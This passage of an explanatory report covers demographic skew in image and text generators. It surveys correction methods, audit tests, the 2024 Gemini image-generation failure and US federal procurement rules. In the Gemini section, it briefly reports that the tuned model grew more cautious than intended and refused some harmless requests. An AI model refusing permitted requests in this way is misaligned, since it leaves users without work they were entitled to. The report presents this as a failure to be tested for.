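| "a person" | 36.3% | 58% |
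| "someone" | 72.5% | 82% |

The edit works for "an individual", whose base rate is close to 7%, but overshoots by 19 points for "a person". For "someone", it moves the result further from the target, because the share of women was already above 39%. Rewriting the prompt can cause the same problem by itself, so if the product expands "a doctor" into a long description of a clinic, the developer has to measure the base rate with the expanded prompt.

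A more reliable method is to add "woman" to 39% of the requests that leave gender open and "man" to the other 61%. The base rate then no longer matters, as long as the model follows the added words. The drawback is that the product must edit every such request, even when the original picture would have been fine.

### Letting the user choose the target

Nizam and Davis developed target-based prompting, which works this way for race and skin tone. A language model looks up the demographic makeup of the occupation, or the user supplies a target, and the program divides the pictures among separate prompts in those proportions. For a set of 50 pictures with a 20% target for one group, ten of the prompts name that group.

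Nizam and Davis compared their method with three others on 30 occupations. They used a version of Stable Diffusion and aimed for equal shares of light, medium and dark skin. EntiGen adds fixed phrases to the prompt, and ITI-GEN learns extra tokens from reference pictures. The table shows the error, which is zero for a perfect match with the target shares.

| Method | High-status jobs | Middle-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
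|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.179 | 0.122 | 0.087 |
| EntiGen | 0.305 | 0.294 | 0.535 |
| ITI-GEN | 0.344 | 0.274 | 0.388 |
| Fair Diffusion | 0.077 | 0.009 | 0.170 |
| Target-based prompting | 0.023 | 0.027 | 0.039 |

EntiGen and ITI-GEN made the skew worse by drawing mostly dark-skinned people. Nizam and Davis attribute this to markedness in captions, which makes a model respond strongly to "dark skin" but weakly to "light skin". Fair Diffusion failed on low-status jobs, where the model already tended to draw darker skin and the steering strengthened that tendency.

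Target-based prompting also reduced the error on three other models, including DALL-E 2, which the researchers could not modify. It adds 0.3 to 0.5 seconds per new prompt. But the language model can get the statistics wrong, and the researchers did not check whether naming a group also changed the clothes or the setting. When the target comes from employment statistics, the prompts name racial groups while the test measures skin tone, so a good skin-tone result doesn't prove the racial shares are right.

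#### Why asking for diversity can overshoot

Simply asking for diversity gives much less control. Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, added diversity instructions to prompts for five jobs on five image models, with ten pictures for each combination. These are some of the results:

| Model and job | Trait | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 Image, CEO | Women | 0% | 100% |
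| Grok-2 Image, software engineer | Women | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini Imagen 4.0, CEO | White people | 100% | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion XL Turbo, nurse | Black people | 0% | 100% |
| DALL·E 3, nurse | Women | 30% | 29% |

Ten pictures are too few to measure a small change, but luck can't explain a jump from none to all. The model probably overshoots because it draws each picture separately. One portrait can't be diverse, so the model may follow the instruction by drawing someone from an under-represented group every time. A program that assigns traits across the whole set avoids this by tracking the proportions.

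In 2024, Google's Gemini varied the people in its images without regard for historical context, so a step that rewrites prompts to add variety must recognise requests that already imply who should appear.

### Correcting text

Language models have a similar problem when each answer depicts one person. Suppose a user asks for a story about an engineer and says that 16% of engineers are women. A model that always chooses the most likely gender will write about a man every time, and each story will look reasonable by itself. The prompt gives the right figure, but the model can't keep count across separate conversations to match it.

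One remedy is to ask the model for several characters with a probability for each, then have ordinary software pick one at random according to those probabilities. *Verbalized Sampling* made creative writing more varied in a similar way, but the method is less certain to help with demographics because the model supplies both the characters and the probabilities. If the model gives a female engineer a probability of 5%, the software will reproduce that skew.

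A developer who knows the target proportions can have software choose the traits before the model writes anything. If the target is 16% women, for example, the software draws "woman" 16% of the time and puts the result in the prompt. This works with any language model that follows instructions, and persona developers use the same approach when they start from census data.

The software should sample related traits together. Suppose a hypothetical country has equal numbers of younger and older doctors, and women are 60% of the younger group and 30% of the older one. Women are then 45% of all doctors. If the software sampled age and gender separately, it would get that total right but make women 45% of both age groups, leaving too few younger women and too many older ones.

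A developer can also tell the model not to mention gender unless it matters. That suits a short textbook example, but it may not correct the skew among characters who are still given a gender. Mistral's animal stories, for example, usually avoided gender, but nearly all the gendered characters were male.

### Choosing a method

The choice of correction depends first on access to the model. A user can change only the request. A deployer, meaning a company that builds a product on someone else's model, can also add software that assigns traits, and can train or steer the model if its weights are public. The model's developer can do all of this and also change the training data.

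How to correct a skewed default also depends on the goal. Someone who needs one picture should describe the person they want, while a company that serves millions of vague requests has to decide what mix of people to show across all of them.

| Goal | User | Deployer | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One particular person | Name the traits that matter | Pass explicit traits on unchanged | Test that the model still follows them |
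| A set that matches known statistics | Write separate prompts in the right proportions | Have software draw the traits, and record the target | Train towards that target |
| A varied set with no agreed statistics | Divide the prompts equally among chosen groups | Let users set the target, with a published fallback | Reward sets that include every group |
| An "ideal" person who isn't always from one group | Describe the qualities and name the traits | Assign traits to these requests as well | Train and test with words such as "professional" and "successful" |
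| A better default for requests nobody foresaw | Not possible | Steer or retrain an open model | Fix captions and data, then train on many kinds of prompt |

For most deployers, having software assign the traits is the best place to start. It works on closed models, the deployer can change the target in minutes, and anyone checking the product can compare the recorded target with the results. Training makes more sense for a developer whose model will reach users through many products, since some of them will have no rewriting step.

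## Checking that a correction has not caused new errors

In early February 2024, Google added an image generator to its Gemini chatbot app and tuned it to show a variety of people. Its pictures included racially diverse Nazis, an example cited in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025). By the end of the month, Google had stopped the generator from drawing people.

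### What Google changed and what failed

Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). The feature used a model called Imagen 2. Google tuned it to avoid violent or sexually explicit pictures and depictions of real people. Google also wanted it to show a range of people, because Gemini has users worldwide. Someone who asks for football players, or for a person walking a dog, probably doesn't want to see people of only one ethnicity.

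The tuning failed to allow for requests that clearly should not produce a range of people, so some users got pictures of the wrong people. Raghavan says that Gemini should respond accurately when a user asks for people in a particular historical or cultural context, or names a type of person, as in "a white veterinarian with a dog". The model also became much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

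Raghavan gives no error rates and doesn't explain whether Google changed the model's weights or had software rewrite the prompts. The correction he describes may have worked well for open requests, such as those for football players or dog walkers, so an audit of open requests alone could have missed the problem.

Google disabled the feature on 22 February, according to Android Central's *Google explains what went wrong with Gemini's AI image generation*. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the responses "completely unacceptable" in a note to staff quoted by Michigan Public (2024), and promised better testing and launch procedures.

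Google restored Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people in stages. In August 2024, *New in Gemini* announced that paying subscribers would get early access to this feature with a new model, Imagen 3, starting in English. The app still would not generate children or photorealistic, identifiable individuals. Free accounts got Imagen 3 around 9 October, the announcement date in BGR's *Imagen 3 Image Generation Model Is Now Available All Gemini Users*, but TechRadar's *Google Gemini's new AI image generator just rolled out to everyone* reports that they still couldn't generate people.

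The later models did not simply keep the old correction. Gemini Flash 2.5 Image, which Balestri tested in January 2026, drew mostly white people.

### How much accuracy a diversity instruction costs

In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested whether telling DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2 to vary the people they draw makes historical images less accurate. They assembled 756 records of groups who took part in historical events, using a language model and Wikipedia to establish which races or genders were present. Two people checked a sample and found about 93% of its entries correct. The researchers then had each model draw the participants with and without the instruction, and used FairFace to label the faces.

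One of their measures asks whether the right groups appear:

*accuracy = (groups correctly shown + groups correctly left out) / all possible groups*

FairFace has seven racial groups. The Founding Fathers were all white, but a picture of them that shows white, Black and East Asian men still scores 5/7, or 71%, because it correctly includes white men and correctly leaves out four other groups. Most viewers would call that picture plainly wrong. The table shows DALL·E 3's results for race.

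| Instruction | Accuracy | Net extra racial groups per picture |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| Show people from diverse racial groups | 56.6% | 2.0 |
| Anyone can have this role, whatever their race | 56.4% | 2.2 |
| Diverse racial groups, plus retrieved facts | 68.6% | 1.0 |
| Anyone can have this role, plus retrieved facts | 69.5% | 1.0 |

Without any diversity instruction, DALL·E 3 was already wrong about an average of 2.5 of the seven groups per picture. The instructions raised that average by about 0.6, so removing them would leave most of the measured error in place.

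Some of that error probably comes from the labels. Even if FairFace labels 95.7% of faces correctly, as in the earlier test on group pictures, it will mislabel at least one face in about 36% of pictures with ten people, and one mistake can add a group that isn't there. DALL·E 3 may also have already been rewriting the prompts to add variety before the researchers added their own instruction.

The paper's headline figure, a 182% increase in excess diversity, averages DALL·E 3's results for race and gender. The increases were 50% and 63% for race but about 300% for gender, partly because the starting figure for gender was so small. One of the two gender results is also identical to a Stable Diffusion result on all four measures, which suggests a copying error.

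The last two rows of the table show the remedy that worked best for race, in which a language model reads Wikipedia passages about the event and adds the relevant facts to the image prompt. Telling the language model to think step by step was less reliable. The model sometimes correctly inferred that only men had taken part in an event, but its plan still included women because of the diversity instruction. However, the test favors the Wikipedia remedy, which searches Wikipedia in the same way the researchers did when they built the answer key.

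### When treating groups alike is the mistake

Language models can make a similar mistake. Wang and colleagues use the term *difference awareness* for a model's ability to treat groups differently when it should. They wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions. In half, the right answer distinguishes between groups. For example, a synagogue hiring an executive director may limit its search to Reform Jews. In the other half, the right answer treats groups alike.

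The researchers use two scores:

*difference awareness = correct distinctions / all questions that call for a distinction*

*contextual awareness = correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + distinctions on questions that call for none)*

Suppose a model makes 600 correct distinctions on 1,000 questions that call for one, and 200 distinctions on 1,000 questions that don't. It scores 0.60 and 0.75. After a developer tells it to avoid bias, the counts fall to 300 and 50, and the scores become 0.30 and 0.86. The second score has improved, but the model now misses 700 real differences instead of 400. (These figures are invented.)

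In tests of ten models in late 2024, GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B scored at least 0.95 on older fairness tests but seldom reached 0.75 on the new ones. Most of the older tests couldn't reveal this problem, because 32 of the 37 fairness benchmarks that Wang and colleagues reviewed rewarded models for ignoring group differences.

The researchers also tested three of the larger models with four existing prompts meant to reduce bias. Difference awareness fell in nearly every case. A model might correctly answer that women were overrepresented in an occupation but, when prompted to be fair, answer that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged distinctions led models to draw more of them where none belonged, and neither kind of prompt specified when a difference matters.

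Half of the benchmarks depend on value judgments, such as whether employers should try harder to recruit from a particular group, and people who disagree with the researchers' values would mark those answers differently. The other half test facts, so they are stronger evidence that a correction can make a model less accurate. However, much of the factual half concerns the United States, and multiple-choice answers may not predict what a model writes in a story.

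### Four failures that an overall count can miss

**A correction may work only on familiar prompts.** Shen and colleagues tested training that made pictures of occupations much more racially balanced, but only about a quarter of the improvement carried over to prompts taken from real captions. An auditor can detect this by comparing the improvement on the developer's prompts with the improvement on new ones.

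**The added group may always appear in the same stereotyped form.** For example, half of the doctors might be women after the correction, but nearly all of them might be treating children while the men perform surgery. To detect this, the auditor has to label other attributes besides demographics, such as clothing, setting or role, and compare them across groups. If the correction works by adding "woman" to the prompt, the auditor can preview the likely result by prompting for "a woman doctor" directly.

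**Correcting one trait may shift the skew to another trait or to a combination of traits.** Shen and colleagues found that correcting race alone widened the gender gap. A skew in a combination is easier to overlook because counting each trait separately can miss it. Suppose 100 pictures show 45 white men, 45 Black women, 5 white women and 5 Black men. Separate counts give 50 men and 50 women, and 50 white and 50 Black people. A table of gender by race would reveal the shortage of white women and Black men.

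**Neutral wording may remove a group altogether.** In the University of Washington's animal stories, most characters had no gender and almost none were female. A correction could produce the same pattern in stories about people:

| Main character, in 100 stories (invented figures) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Man | 60 | 25 |
| Woman | 30 | 5 |
| No gender given | 10 | 70 |

The gap between men and women shrinks from 30 points to 20, so a score based on that gap improves. But the number of stories with women falls from 30 to five, and women's share of the gendered characters falls from 33% to 17%. Auditors should report all three counts.

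### A test set for a corrected system

A useful test set includes requests where the correction should change the result and requests where it should not. The thresholds below are suggestions, and a developer should choose the final values before running the test.

| Kind of request | Examples | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Open | "a doctor", "someone walking a dog" | Each group, and each important combination of groups, is within 5 points of the declared target. Clothing and roles don't differ sharply by group. |
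| Historically specific | "the signers of the Declaration of Independence", "the Tuskegee Airmen" | No more pictures contain a historically wrong group than before the correction, and the system doesn't refuse. |
| Names a trait | "a Black teacher in a classroom", "a white veterinarian with a dog" | At least 99% show the named trait. Refusals are equally rare for every group, and traits left open still meet the target. |
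| Group scene | "a surgical team at work" | The total meets the target, groups appear together within pictures, and no group gets nearly all the leading roles. |
| Unlike the tuning prompts | Rare jobs, long captions, other languages | No skew is larger than before, and at least half of the improvement on familiar prompts carries over. |

The historical requests should include some events where all the participants were from one group, some where they were all from a different group, and some where they were mixed. Otherwise a system could pass by making everyone in the past white. People should check these pictures by eye, because one mislabelled face can make an accurate picture look like a failure.

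The number of pictures an auditor needs depends on the pass condition. About 400 pictures per prompt give a margin of error of five percentage points for a share near 50%. To show that a system fails to depict a trait named in the prompt less than 1% of the time, an auditor needs about 300 pictures with no failures.

Running many checks will also produce some false alarms. If a system has no new errors, and each of 20 independent checks has a 5% chance of wrongly failing it, the system has a 64% chance of failing at least one. The auditor should repeat any failed check with new pictures before concluding that the correction caused the failure.

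The auditor should run the whole set with the correction on and again with it off, because Wan and colleagues' results show how many errors can exist before any correction. For a language model, the set should also include pairs of factual questions like those Wang and colleagues used. The people who tune the system should not see the prompts, or those in the "unlike the tuning prompts" row will soon stop fitting that description.

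### Whether to correct a default silently

People generally agree that a request for a white veterinarian should produce one, but they disagree about requests that don't specify demographics, where a product can change who appears without telling the user.

The case for correcting the picture is that the user didn't ask for the uncorrected one either. Someone who types "a doctor" has not asked for a man, but may get one because of how people write captions or because a sampling setting favours the majority. The company chose the training data and the settings, so leaving the result alone is also a choice of default for everyone who uses the product, and the company may as well choose a fair one.

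The case against hidden edits is that users should get what they asked for, and a hidden edit can contradict something they meant but didn't spell out. A person who asks for the Founding Fathers has no reason to add "white". Users also can't correct an edit they can't see, or tell why the picture is wrong. The target is open to dispute too, since reasonable people may prefer workforce shares to equal shares, and a hidden edit makes that choice for them.

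One reply to the first case is that an accidental skew from the training data differs from a deliberate decision to change who appears. That distinction is fair when a company doesn't know about the skew, but much weaker once the company has measured it and decided to leave it.

Much of the objection is to the secrecy, which a company can fix by publishing its target, showing users the rewritten prompt and letting them switch the correction off. Wang and colleagues recommend offering several options when a request is ambiguous. They cite translations of the Turkish sentence "o bir doktor", which doesn't specify gender, as both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor". An image app could similarly show a varied set and let the user choose. This doesn't help when another program requests a single picture, so that program's developer would still need a published default.

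### The US order on "woke AI"

The dispute has since reached US government purchasing. On 23 July 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which applies only to language models that federal agencies buy. Among its reasons, the order cites an unnamed model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings, and another that refused to make pictures celebrating white people's achievements.

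The order requires models to be truthful when users seek facts and to be ideologically neutral. To meet the neutrality requirement, developers may not intentionally build in "partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

The order treats diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that includes "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs". This could cover a correction that aims for equal shares, although the order does not mention such targets. A correction is more likely to qualify for the exception if users can see it. Vendors can also meet the neutrality condition by disclosing their system prompts, specifications or evaluations.

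The order's best-known examples are pictures, but it defines a language model as a model that produces natural-language responses. The guidance that followed on 11 December 2025, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), tells agencies to apply it to image generators only "where practicable". Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies.

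The guidance mainly requires vendors to provide information. Agencies must ask them for a usage policy, documentation about the model, help for users and a way to report bad outputs. They may also ask for system prompts and the results of bias tests. The guidance doesn't ban any particular model, as the law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules.

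The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, then drafted a contract clause. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to parts of the draft, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). The final version drops the ban on ideological judgments and most references to "unbiased AI principles", according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately.

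The government can still test a model for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and suspend its use at any time. Contractors have seven days to report a significant change that makes outputs materially more biased. A contractor that changes how its model depicts people by default would therefore need to test the model before and after the change to know whether it must report it.

The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, and formal rulemaking will follow, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). The order and the guidance remain in force. On 20 October, the Pentagon issued contract templates for applying them and told its purchasing officials that compliance was mandatory, according to Harper's *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (2026). The guidance will expire on 11 December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.
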